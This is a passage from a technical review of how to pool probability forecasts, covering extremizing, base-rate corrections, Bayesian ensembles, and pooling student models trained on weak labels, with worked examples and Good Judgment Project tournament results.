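With no overlap, the factor can exceed the number of forecasters. Two people with separate 40% shares hold 80% of what determines the answer, so together they can be very sure of it. Overlap quickly removes this advantage. Since g cannot exceed 1/λ, a group whose members have half their evidence in common counts for less than two forecasters with separate evidence, however many members it has. Adding students to a pool therefore doesn't justify extremizing much more if they have mostly learned the same things.

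Satopää and colleagues also compare the mean probit with the probit of the forecast that someone with all the members' evidence would make. The ratio of the second to the first varies from question to question and can fall below 1, so extremizing sometimes makes a forecast worse. But unless the members all use the same information, the ratio exceeds 1 more than half the time, so a small push away from 0.5 is more likely to help than to hurt.

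Estimating the shares δ and λ doesn't require any true answers. In the model, forecasts far from 0.5 indicate well-informed forecasters, and similar forecasts indicate overlapping information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's 2014 preprint applies this method to 44 top performers from a forecasting tournament, who gave probabilities for 123 events. The method's Brier score was 0.123, against 0.128 for the logarithmic pool and 0.132 for the plain average. The calibration part of the score was 0.020, against 0.025 and 0.026 respectively.

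This is encouraging for pools trained on weak labels, where true answers are scarce, though 123 events is a small sample. The model also starts from even odds, but only 18.7% of these events happened.

### The base rate as the reference point

Pushing a pooled probability away from 0.5 can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.1, and two forecasters with independent signals both raise their probability to 0.3. Both have found evidence for the event, so their combined probability should be above 0.3. Doubling the log odds of their average lowers it to 0.16, because the formula treats any probability below 0.5 as evidence against the event.

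The correct calculation starts from the base rate, whose odds are 1 to 9. A forecast of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, so each signal has multiplied the odds by 27/7, or about 3.86. Applying both signals gives

(1/9) × 3.86 × 3.86 ≈ 1.65, or a probability of 0.62

Each forecaster's log odds already include the log odds of the base rate, L₀. Adding up n forecasts counts the base rate n times, so n − 1 of these copies have to come out again. For independent signals, this gives

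combined log odds = L₀ + n × (mean log odds − L₀)

Replacing n with a smaller factor d accounts for overlapping evidence. When the base rate is 0.5, L₀ is zero and the formula reduces to multiplying the log odds by d. A benchmark with equal numbers of yes and no answers therefore does not reveal the error from ignoring the base rate. The error does appear if, for example, each option of a four-way multiple-choice question becomes a separate yes-or-no question with a base rate of 0.25.

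Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, define extremizing as moving a probability away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so they call a 40% forecast of rain there more extreme than a 30% forecast. Earlier definitions, including those of Baron and colleagues and of Satopää and colleagues, measured the distance from 50% and would have called the 30% forecast more extreme. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* also describes a move away from the prior probability as the more precise definition.

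### When the average should be less extreme

Lichtendahl and colleagues ask what a decision-maker should conclude from several forecasts if everyone reasons by Bayes' rule. They call the resulting formulas Bayesian ensembles. In one of their models, the default rate on a set of loans is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see how two past loans turned out, then state the probability that the next one will default. An expert who saw two defaults says 0.75, and one who saw a single default says 0.50. The table compares the case where the experts saw four different loans with the case where they had one loan in common.

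| The two forecasts | Average | Right answer, four different loans | Right answer, one loan in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

When two experts share a loan and forecast 0.75 and 0.50, their average of 0.625 is too extreme. The expert who forecast 0.75 saw only defaults, so the shared loan must have defaulted. It raised both forecasts, so the average counts it twice. Together the experts saw two defaults among three loans, which supports a forecast of 0.60.

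An average can be too extreme even when the forecasts share no evidence, particularly when they lie on both sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 and two independent forecasts are 0.02 and 0.30. Their average is 0.16, which is above the base rate. But the low forecast divides the base-rate odds by 5.4, while the high one multiplies them by only 3.9, so the correct pooled probability is 0.07, which is below the base rate.

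Lichtendahl and colleagues also derive a formula for k interchangeable experts whose evidence has correlation ρ. It adds up their suitably transformed forecasts, each with a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The experts' total weight has the same form as g in the partial-information model, with correlation in place of overlap. The base rate's weight is 1 minus that total, so it is negative when the total exceeds 1. With two experts and a correlation of 0.5, for example, each expert gets a weight of 2/3 and the base rate gets −1/3.

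The 2017 paper tests a flexible version on about a million home loans and 73,000 used-car purchases, with base rates of 8.5% for default and 12.3% for a defective car. It combines a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted decision trees. All three learned from the same data, so their information probably overlapped a lot. The ensemble still made the average more extreme in about 80% of cases in both data sets, and less extreme in the rest. In the later published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the share made less extreme ranges from 18% to 73% across several data sets, and is much higher when the forecasts lie on both sides of the base rate.

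The gains in accuracy were small. On the home loans, the logarithmic score (lower is better) was 0.2347 for the plain average, 0.2337 for the best single model and 0.2327 for the Bayesian ensemble. A logarithmic pool with a fitted factor, which ignores the base rate, scored 0.2329. The ensemble's lead of 0.0002 over the logarithmic pool is weak evidence that it is better, because Lichtendahl and colleagues chose one of the ensemble's parameters to minimize the score on the same held-out data. The results show more clearly that an equal-weight average can do worse than its best member, and that fitted weights or factors can correct this when true answers are plentiful.

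### The safest factor when the overlap is unknown

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that works tolerably well however the experts' information is related. They study a rule that Satopää and Ungar (2015) had proposed for forecasts of real-valued quantities:

pool = base rate + d × (average forecast − base rate)

For a quantity such as economic growth, the prior expected value replaces the base rate. A probability also fits this setup because it is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule stretches the average on its original scale, not in log odds.

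Any guarantee about a pooled probability requires some assumption about the signals the experts see. Suppose two experts each see a separate fair coin toss, and the answer is yes if the tosses differ. Each expert says 0.5, and no formula can recover the answer from those two forecasts, even though the two tosses together determine it.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that signals have diminishing returns, in a sense they call projective substitutes. For any two groups of experts, the first group's expected squared error in predicting the second group's combined belief must not increase when both groups learn one more expert's signal. The coin tosses violate this condition. If each group is a single expert, the first can predict the second's belief perfectly, since it is always 0.5. If both then learn the first toss, which the first expert already knew, the second expert knows both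 tosses and is certain of the answer. The first expert cannot tell which answer that is, so the expected squared error rises from zero to 0.25. The signals do not have diminishing returns here because a toss is worth more to an expert who already knows the other one.

The table shows the share of the maximum possible reduction in squared error that each method is guaranteed to achieve. Reductions are measured relative to always stating the base rate, and the maximum is what someone with all the signals would achieve.

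| Number of experts | Best guaranteed factor d | One expert at random | Plain average | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

The factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. For two experts, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other method that uses only the forecasts and the base rate can guarantee more than 0.760. They leave open whether a more complicated rule could do better for larger groups.

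The factor stays small because too much extremizing can be much worse than ignoring the experts. In one of their examples, the unknown quantity is the sum of ten signals, each with mean zero. If the signals are independent, each expert reports only their own signal, so the right factor is 10. If the signals are identical, each expert already reports the correct total, so the right factor is 1. Compared with ignoring the experts, using 1 when the signals are independent reduces the squared error by 19%, but using 10 when they are identical multiplies it by 81. The best compromise between the two cases is about 1.8.

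For two forecasts of 0.3 with a base rate of 0.1, the worst-case rule gives 0.36, which is much closer to the 0.30 justified by fully shared evidence than to the 0.62 justified by independent evidence. The rule can also give probabilities above 1, such as 1.07 for ten forecasts that average 0.7 with the same base rate. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* avoids this by applying the factor to log odds instead, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

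### What the models need to know

| Method | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Factor n around the base rate | The base rate, and members with no evidence in common | Severe overconfidence if evidence overlaps |
| Partial-information model with symmetric members | Even starting odds, and estimates of δ and λ | Overconfident members look well informed |
| Fitted Bayesian ensemble | Many questions with true answers | Fitting errors when answers are scarce |
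| Worst-case factor | The base rate, and signals with diminishing returns | Too much caution when evidence is mostly separate |

Overestimating or underestimating the overlap in evidence can worsen the expected score. With the same ten forecasts of 0.6, stating 0.983 when the evidence is all shared adds 0.147 to the expected Brier score, and so does stating 0.6 when the evidence is independent. With the logarithmic score, the overconfident mistake adds 0.97 and the underconfident one only 0.43. Someone who is unsure about the overlap and cares about rare, confident errors should therefore choose a factor nearer 1.

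*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives a medical example of the same danger. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test is ten times as likely for someone who has it, so one positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. Five positive results raise it to 99% if the tests are independent, but only to about 1% if the tests always err together.

The effect of an error in the base rate also grows with the factor. With two independent forecasts of 0.3, the right answer is 0.78 for a base rate of 0.05, 0.62 for 0.1 and 0.42 for 0.2. An error in the base rate's log odds shifts the result's log odds by d − 1 times as much in the opposite direction, or nine times as much with ten independent forecasts. Students trained on weak labels may also have learned the wrong base rate from a supervisor that labels too many examples positive. Correcting for this means subtracting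 the log odds of the learned rate from each student's log odds, then adding the log odds of the true rate once to the combined log odds.

The theory behind all four methods assumes calibrated members, although a fitted ensemble can correct some miscalibration if it has enough true answers. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a later model that separates bias and noise from information. This matters because overconfidence can remove the need to extremize. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and two students have independent evidence that is right 70% of the time, but each claims to be 85% sure. When both say 0.85, the answer is yes 84% of the time, so their plain average is almost exactly right. Doubling the log odds of that average would raise it to 0.97.

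## Which errors pooling can remove when students learn from weak labels

Students of one supervisor all learn from the same wrong labels, so they share much of their error, and averaging cannot remove the shared part. How much pooling helps depends on how much of their error is not shared, and on how much of the supervisor's error each student has already removed on its own.

### Shared and individual error

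Take a question whose right probability is q. Student i's error on it has two parts:

pᵢ − q = s + vᵢ

Here s is the error shared by all the students a trainer could have produced from the same labels by changing the seed, the data order or the pretrained starting model, and it equals their average error. The term vᵢ is student i's deviation from that average. The deviations average to zero, and those from separate training runs are unrelated.

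A linear pool of n equally weighted students has the error s + (v₁ + … + vₙ) ÷ n. Squaring it and averaging over questions and training runs makes the cross terms vanish, which leaves

pool's expected squared error = S + V ÷ n

S, the shared variance, is the average of s², including any bias that is the same on every question. V, the individual variance, is the average of vᵢ². With S = 0.09 and V = 0.03, one student has an error of 0.12, four students have 0.0975 and sixteen have 0.092. Adding more students never brings the error below 0.09, and pooling four removes three quarters of the 0.03 that pooling can remove. The errors of any two students have a correlation of 0.09 ÷ 0.12 = 0.75, so a pool of any size reduces error no more than 1.33 students with unrelated errors would.

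The students' disagreement measures V but not S. The average squared distance between the four students and their pool is 0.03 × 3/4 = 0.0225, which is exactly the pool's advantage over one student. A shared error moves all four by the same amount and leaves their disagreement unchanged, so close agreement doesn't show that they are right. The disagreement also limits how much overconfidence pooling can offset to twice its own value, which is only 0.045 here.

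Using several supervisors can reduce the shared part. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.09 is common to all available supervisors, perhaps because they started from the same pretrained model, and the other 0.04 is specific to each one. The table shows the error of four pooled students.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, four students | 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 ÷ 4 | 0.0975 |
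| Two supervisors, two students each | 0.05 + 0.04 ÷ 2 + 0.03 ÷ 4 | 0.0775 |
| Four supervisors, one student each | 0.05 + 0.04 ÷ 4 + 0.03 ÷ 4 | 0.0675 |

If the supervisors are equally good, a new supervisor is always worth more than a new seed.

Weak labels tend to produce a large S because their errors are systematic. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that errors in labels from another model do not come from a random process. Random errors would average out over a large training set, and Burns and colleagues tested this difference by comparing random label errors with errors a student could imitate. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves for a regression model that training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, because the labels' bias remains even with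 unlimited data. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than students trained on true labels, and cites theoretical work that attributes this gap to inherited mistakes and the supervisor's inability to represent everything the task needs.

### What the pool has to beat

Suppose the supervisor in the first example has a squared error of 0.15 and a student trained on true labels has 0.05. A single student trained on weak labels, with an error of 0.12, closes 30% of the gap between them. A pool of four such students closes 52.5%, so pooling adds 22.5 percentage points. An unlimited pool would close 60%, and adding more seeds cannot close the remaining 40%.

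Comparing the pool with a single student trained on true labels also overstates how much of the gap the pool closes, because that student has individual error that pooling would reduce. If 0.02 of its 0.05 error is individual, a pool of four such students would have an error of 0.035. Measured against that pool, the four weakly trained students would close only 46% of the gap.

### Why disagreeing with the supervisor can help

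A student can remove some of its supervisor's error without any pooling. Suppose a question comes in two wordings, and the right probability is 0.8 for both. The supervisor gives 0.9 for one wording and 0.5 for the other. The student's features do not distinguish the wordings, so the student must give both the same probability, and 0.7 fits the supervisor's labels best in squared error. The supervisor's mean squared error is (0.1² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.05, and the student's is 0.1² = 0.01. The student's error is lower by 0.04, which equals the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities (0.2²).

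Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this difference the misfit and prove that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Error is measured as squared error, and the student must find the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels. The functions the student can learn must include the true function and form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex if training adjusts only a final linear layer.

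The proof writes w for the supervisor's predictions, s for the student's and t for the truth.

1. Since w − t = (w − s) + (s − t), the supervisor's error equals the misfit plus the student's error plus twice the mean of (w − s)(s − t).
2. Convexity means that the student could have moved a small step from s towards t. That step cannot bring it closer to w, because s is already the closest point in the set.
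3. The mean of (w − s)(s − t) therefore cannot be negative, and dropping it gives the inequality.

A student that can copy its supervisor exactly has no misfit and gains nothing. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly and does not improve on it, while one that uses sentence representations from a pretrained model does. Their theory covers cases where wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. A student that treats neighbours alike cannot fit the wrong labels without getting some of those neighbours wrong.

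Charikar and his co-authors also prove a version with weaker conditions, but its error terms can be large. If the best student still has an error of ε on true labels, the bound loosens by a term proportional to √ε, so an error of 0.01 adds on the order of 0.1. Another term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

These terms seem to matter in practice. In one experiment, Charikar and colleagues used eight small transformers to supervise a larger one in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fats. The student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit performed best, but every student's actual error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than its own value. When they swapped the models' roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, misfit measured how much worse the student did than its supervisor, rather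 than how much better. Disagreement with the supervisor therefore indicates improvement only if the student has the better representation, and unlabelled data alone cannot establish that it does.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to the logarithmic score. Misfit is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the supervisor, the reverse of the direction that training normally minimizes. In the two-wordings example, ordinary training gives 0.7, the linear pool of the supervisor's two answers, while minimizing the reverse divergence gives 0.75, their logarithmic pool. The expected logarithmic score falls from 0.619 for the supervisor to 0.507 for the student trained this second way, and the misfit again equals this gain of 0.112.

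Mulgund and Pabbaraju's student is a weighted average of k logistic regression layers on top of one pretrained model, because a single layer does not give a convex set of probabilities. The inequality then holds up to an error term that shrinks as 1/√k. This student is a linear pool, but unlike the members of a pool of separate students, its layers learn together from one set of labels, and averaging them enlarges the set of functions the student can learn. In tests with k = 100, GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models on four text datasets. The student's loss was always lower than the supervisor's, although the gain was smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the shortfall to students being unable to represent the truth exactly, even when trained on true labels.

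### Students that approximate an average supervisor

A supervisor fine-tuned on a different sample of true answers would have given somewhat different labels, and several such supervisors could have produced the same student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) average over all the supervisors that could have produced a given student, weighting each by its probability given that student. If the student's predictions match this average, its expected error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the expected misfit between the two.

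The arithmetic is the same as for the two wordings. Suppose two supervisors are equally likely, one gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and a student trained on either would predict 0.7. If the true probability is 0.8, the supervisors' mean squared error is 0.05 and the student's is 0.01. The student is still off by 0.1, which is the error of the supervisors' average prediction. For the logarithmic score, the relevant average is geometric, as in the logarithmic pool.

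This result holds even if the set is not convex and the student cannot represent the truth. If the student only approximates the average supervisor, the inequality has an extra term. For squared error, this term is twice the student's root-mean-square error times its root-mean-square distance from the average. If these are 0.3 and 0.05, the term is 0.03, so the inequality guarantees a gain only when the misfit exceeds 0.03.

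Xu and colleagues show that a very large student can reach this average in a linear example. The supervisor's weights vary randomly around a fixed mean, and the student has fewer labels than the supervisor has weights. As the student grows, the extra term vanishes and the misfit approaches

B × (1 − labels ÷ supervisor's weights)

where B is the variance of the supervisor's weights. With 1,000 weights and 250 labels, the student removes about 75% of the random variation in the supervisor's predictions. With 900 labels, it removes about 10%. The example is less encouraging than it looks, though. Its assumptions make the average supervisor's predictions shrink towards zero as the models grow, so almost everything in the labels is random variation, and a student can improve just by making smaller predictions. A useful supervisor's labels also contain a signal, and a student with few labels loses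 part of it.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this trade-off between signal and noise in linear models. The supervisor and student have the same capacity and training rule, and both train until they fit their labels exactly. The student beats the supervisor only if the number of weak labels lies in a certain range. It learns too little of the truth if there are fewer labels, and also learns the supervisor's noise if there are more. They cite a large study of language models in which adding labels from the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

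Pooling can ease this trade-off if the students learn from different questions. Suppose the true predictions have a mean square of 1, and the supervisor adds unrelated noise with a mean square of 0.5, both spread evenly over all the model's weights. Each student trains on its own random questions, two for every three weights, and ends up with the smallest weights that fit their labels exactly. It keeps a random two thirds of the directions in which the supervisor's predictions can vary. Losing a third of the true predictions adds 1/3 to its mean squared error, and keeping two thirds of the noise adds another 1/3, for a total of 0.67.

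| Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.50 |
| One student | 0.67 |
| Pool of two students | 0.50 |
| Pool of four students | 0.42 |
| Unlimited pool | 0.33 |

The average of four students predicts better than the supervisor, although each student alone predicts worse. Each student learns from different questions and so loses different directions of the supervisor's weights. As more students are added, their average approaches the supervisor's predictions shrunk by a third. Someone who knew the right amount of shrinkage could apply it to the supervisor's predictions directly. If the students all learned from the same questions, they would be identical and averaging them would change nothing. Averaging also changes nothing when each student has at least as many labels as weights, because every student then reproduces the supervisor exactly.

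### How much of an ensemble's work one student does

Pooling can only remove variation that the individual students have not already removed. In the two-wordings example, a single student averages its supervisor's answers to questions it treats alike. Other students with the same features would also output 0.7, so pooling them would add nothing.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several supervisors from one pretrained model on separate subsets of the data and averaged their labels. Students from the GPT-2 and Qwen families had lower test losses with the averaged labels than with a single supervisor's, mainly because their variance was lower. The difference narrowed as the students grew, which suggests that larger students already do some of this averaging. Bias, which averaging cannot reduce, accounted for most of the loss in both cases. These experiments pooled supervisors, so they are only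 indirect evidence about pooled students.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that confident students are more likely to beat their supervisors on the logarithmic score. Even so, a student's confidence shouldn't be taken at face value. Making its probabilities more extreme increases the misfit but can also move the student away from the average supervisor, which enlarges the extra term and weakens the guarantee.

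### Supervisor errors after the student's filtering

Li and Cai show that it can be a mistake to prefer supervisors that are accurate and err on different examples, because the pool contains only the errors that the students learn. Their main example is a student that trains a linear layer on fixed features with squared error.

1. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they cannot. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the supervisor's error.
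2. The best fit to the labels reproduces the representable part in full and drops the rest.
3. The student also misses whatever part of the truth its features cannot represent. The mean square of that part is its floor, which is also the error of a student trained on true labels.
4. The student's error is therefore the floor plus the representable part of the supervisor's error. It beats the supervisor if the part it drops is larger than the floor.

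For example, suppose the supervisors' average error is 5 and the floor is 2. If 4 of the 5 is error the student cannot represent, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If only 1 is, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, even though the supervisors are equally accurate. When the floor is zero, the gain equals the misfit, as in the two-wordings example.

For linear learners like these, training one student on mixed labels gives the same result as mixing students trained on each supervisor's labels. The four steps therefore apply to a pool too, with the weighted average of the supervisors' errors replacing the single supervisor's error. The table adapts two of Li and Cai's examples, in which u is an error the student can represent and v is one it cannot. The two errors are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1.

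| Errors of the two supervisors | Best average of the supervisors | Best pool of their students, above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| u + v and 2v | 2, using only the first | 0, using only the second |
| u + v and u − v | 1, using equal weights | 1, using any weights |

In the first row, the second supervisor has twice the squared error of the first, but its student is as good as one trained on true labels. In the second row, averaging the supervisors halves their error, but both students have learned the same mistake. Whether pooling students is worthwhile therefore depends on the correlation between the students' errors, and a low correlation between the supervisors' errors is not enough.

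The best weights for averaging the supervisors can be very bad for the students. Suppose one supervisor's error has a representable part of 0.01 and an unrepresentable part of 99, the other's has a representable part of 1 and an unrepresentable part of 0.01, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The best weights for averaging the supervisors give the first about 1%, and the pooled students then inherit an error of 0.98. The best weights for the students give it about 99%, which reduces the inherited error to 0.01.

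### Identical unlabelled data, opposite best weights

Unlabelled data is not enough to determine which weights are best for the students. Li and Cai prove this with two possible worlds that differ only in the right answers. Each question consists of three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each +1 or −1, and the task is to predict a number. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other predicts −2u + z − v. The students' features can represent u and z but not v, so the students predict 2u + z and −2u + z. The right answer is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B.

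| Predictor | Squared error in world A | Squared error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Pool with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Pool with weights 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Pool with weights 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Student trained on true labels | 1 | 1 |

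The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in world A and the reverse in world B. The questions, labels and students are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must choose its weights in the same way in both. Li and Cai prove that every such method has an expected error at least 0.25 above that of the best pool in at least one of the worlds. Equal weights achieve this limit, which is a good argument for a plain average when there are no true labels. In this example, the plain average also beats both supervisors, although neither student beats the better supervisor.

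Both students predict z, which is unrelated to the truth. Comparing their predictions does not reveal this shared error, because it cancels out of their difference, and weights that sum to one cannot remove it. It therefore adds 1 to the error of every pool. The floor adds another 1 because no student can represent v.

A few true labels can be enough to choose the weights. The only missing quantity is the average product of the true answer and the difference between the two students' predictions, which is 2 in world A and −2 in world B. With 16 true labels, the sample average has the right sign about 96% of the time. Estimating the best weights directly from n labels gives an expected excess error of 1/n. Equal weights have an excess error of 0.25, so four labels give no expected improvement, while 16 reduce the excess to about 0.06.

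With m supervisors, there are up to m − 1 such averages to estimate, and the excess error grows roughly in proportion to (m − 1)/n. Ten supervisors may need nine times as many true labels as two for the same excess error. Fewer labels may be enough if the supervisors' training rules are known exactly, but such knowledge is unlikely when the supervisors are people or language models. However many true labels there are, no choice of weights can reduce the error below that of the best pool, which is 2 in this example.

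### Where fine-tuning breaks the argument

Li and Cai's results require a fixed linear rule that turns labels into predictions. Fine-tuning a whole neural network violates this requirement because the features change in response to the labels, so one student may learn an error that another drops. Choosing a new stopping time or amount of regularization for each set of labels also violates it, even if the model is linear. Their theory also does not cover the logarithmic score, which most classifiers are trained with.

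With the auxiliary confidence loss, which pulls each training target towards the student's own rounded answer, averaging the labels can lead to a much more confident prediction than averaging the students' predictions. Suppose two supervisors assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the target weights the label and the rounded answer equally, and each student's rounded answer matches its rounded label. Students trained separately have targets of 0.95 and 0.15, which average 0.55. A single student trained on the averaged label of 0.6 has a target of 0.8.

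The formula S + V ÷ n does not depend on linearity, so it still applies to pools of fine-tuned students. But for these students, we can no longer derive which of the supervisors' errors will end up in S. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. In one constructed ensemble, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. They leave open how often real supervisors resemble the structured case.

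## Evidence from forecasting tournaments

When hundreds of people forecast the same event, the average of their probabilities is usually on the correct side of 50% but far too close to it. In data from the largest geopolitical tournament, extremizing the average by a fitted factor of about 3.4 cut its Brier score by 38% without making it right more often. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the best factor was only about 1.5. Tournaments between AI forecasters suggest that choosing good forecasters to average matters more than including many.

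### The Good Judgment Project

In September 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, had the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project. Its forecasters answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Most questions had two possible outcomes. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their forecasts at any time.

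The first year began with 2,246 participants, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities and the rest traded in prediction markets. The project randomly assigned those who stated probabilities to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, or to work in teams. Some also received 45 minutes of training. For the second year, the project put the 60 best performers, whom it called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

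In the last week of second-year questions, untrained people working alone had a Brier score of 0.13, untrained team members 0.08 and superforecasters 0.035. Scores on the scale used here are half those on Mellers and colleagues' scale. Superforecasters were better calibrated than the other groups, but their lead came largely from more informative forecasts.

### Overconfident people, underconfident averages

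Individual forecasters were slightly overconfident. Mellers and colleagues grouped forecasts by stated confidence and found that, at every level, the outcome people favoured happened less often than they predicted. This was true even of superforecasters. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, and those made in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time.

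Yet the project's best pooling algorithm made the average forecast more extreme. Averaging explains why this helped, because it pushes forecasts further towards underconfidence the more the members disagree, and hundreds of people with different information disagree a lot. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, justify extremizing partly by arguing that individual predictions are themselves too close to 0.5. Mellers and colleagues later published calibration curves that contradict this, so averaging is the more likely cause of the underconfidence.

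Ungar and colleagues tested several ways of pooling the first year's forecasts. They gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and they extremized the result. Extremizing helped most, and weighting by test scores helped least. Asking people how expert they were on each question added little, because they judged their own expertise poorly.

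Extremizing after averaging worked much better than extremizing each forecast first. For example, with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 and an extremizing factor of 3, averaging first gives 0.70, which extremizing raises to 0.93. Extremizing first raises the 0.9 to 0.999 but leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so the average is only 0.75. The order makes no difference if we average log odds instead of probabilities.

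The choice of formula even changed which kind of group seemed to forecast best. The teams' average was less accurate than prediction markets without any of these adjustments, but more accurate with all of them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a similar result from two seasons with 261 events and more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of stated probabilities, but less accurate than team forecasts pooled with recalibration and weights for recency and past performance. So the teams' forecasts needed adjusting too, even though their members had already shared information.

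### How large the fitted factors are

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derive a pool from a model of how experts state probabilities. In the model, each expert's log odds are the correct log odds divided by a constant, plus random noise. Averaging removes the noise, and multiplying by the constant undoes the division. The result is the extremized logarithmic pool. The constant is the only number to fit, which limits overfitting. The pool outperformed several widely used pools on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The best value of the constant is usually quoted as between 1.16 and 3.92. That range is too wide to be of much practical use, because a pooled probability of 0.70 could become anything from 0.73 to 0.97.

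*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* compares eight pooling methods on 462 events from the Good Judgment Project, each with about 500 forecasters, and on 500 general-knowledge statements, each judged by about 100 people. About 20% of the events happened, and half of the statements were true. The table gives Brier scores on questions held out from fitting.

| Pool | World events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
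| Plain average | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Average of the middle 20% of forecasts | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Share of forecasters who lean towards yes | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| Average of the most tightly clustered forecasts | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Extremized average | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Average of the five forecasters with the best record | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Extremized average with skew adjustment | 0.046 | 0.098 |

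In forecasts of world events, the logarithmic pool gets nearly all the benefit of extremizing without a fitted factor. Its forecasts are bold partly because some people answered 0% or 100%. The comparison replaces these answers with 0.05% and 99.95%, which have log odds of about −7.6 and 7.6, so a few of them can move the mean log odds a long way. Four in five events in the tournament did not happen, so forecasts near zero were usually right. Extreme forecasts from badly overconfident student models might be wrong more often.

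The extremized average takes the log odds of the plain average, multiplies them by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant. On world events, both averages were on the right side of 0.5 about 91% of the time, so the improvement from 0.098 to 0.061 came from better probabilities rather than more correct answers.

On general knowledge, extremizing the average raised its accuracy from 75% to 85%. Multiplying log odds by a positive number cannot change which side of 0.5 a forecast is on, so this gain came from the added constant. The average judgment leaned towards "true" for about 75% of the statements, perhaps because many of the false ones were true facts with a key word changed, so they sounded credible. A negative constant corrected this bias. Student models that have learned from their supervisor to answer yes too often could benefit from the same correction, but estimating the constant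 requires correct labels.

### One factor for every question

Ungar and colleagues used a transformation strength of 3 to 4 but doubted that it was best for every problem. They argued that nobody has much private knowledge about exchange rates, whereas a few people may know the result of a rigged election in advance. They also suggested that no extremizing may be needed when everyone gives the same forecast. Agreement alone doesn't justify that conclusion, since forecasters with independent evidence can also agree.

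The skew adjustment in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* changes the pool according to the pattern of the individual forecasts. Suppose most people give an event a probability near 0.2 and a small group gives it 0.95. The small group may know something the others don't. It also stretches the upper tail of the forecasts, which gives them positive skewness. Forecasts with a mean near 0 or 1 are skewed even without such a minority, so the method subtracts the skewness of a beta distribution with the same mean and variance. The pool is then

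pooled log odds = a + b × log odds of the average + c × ∛(excess skewness)

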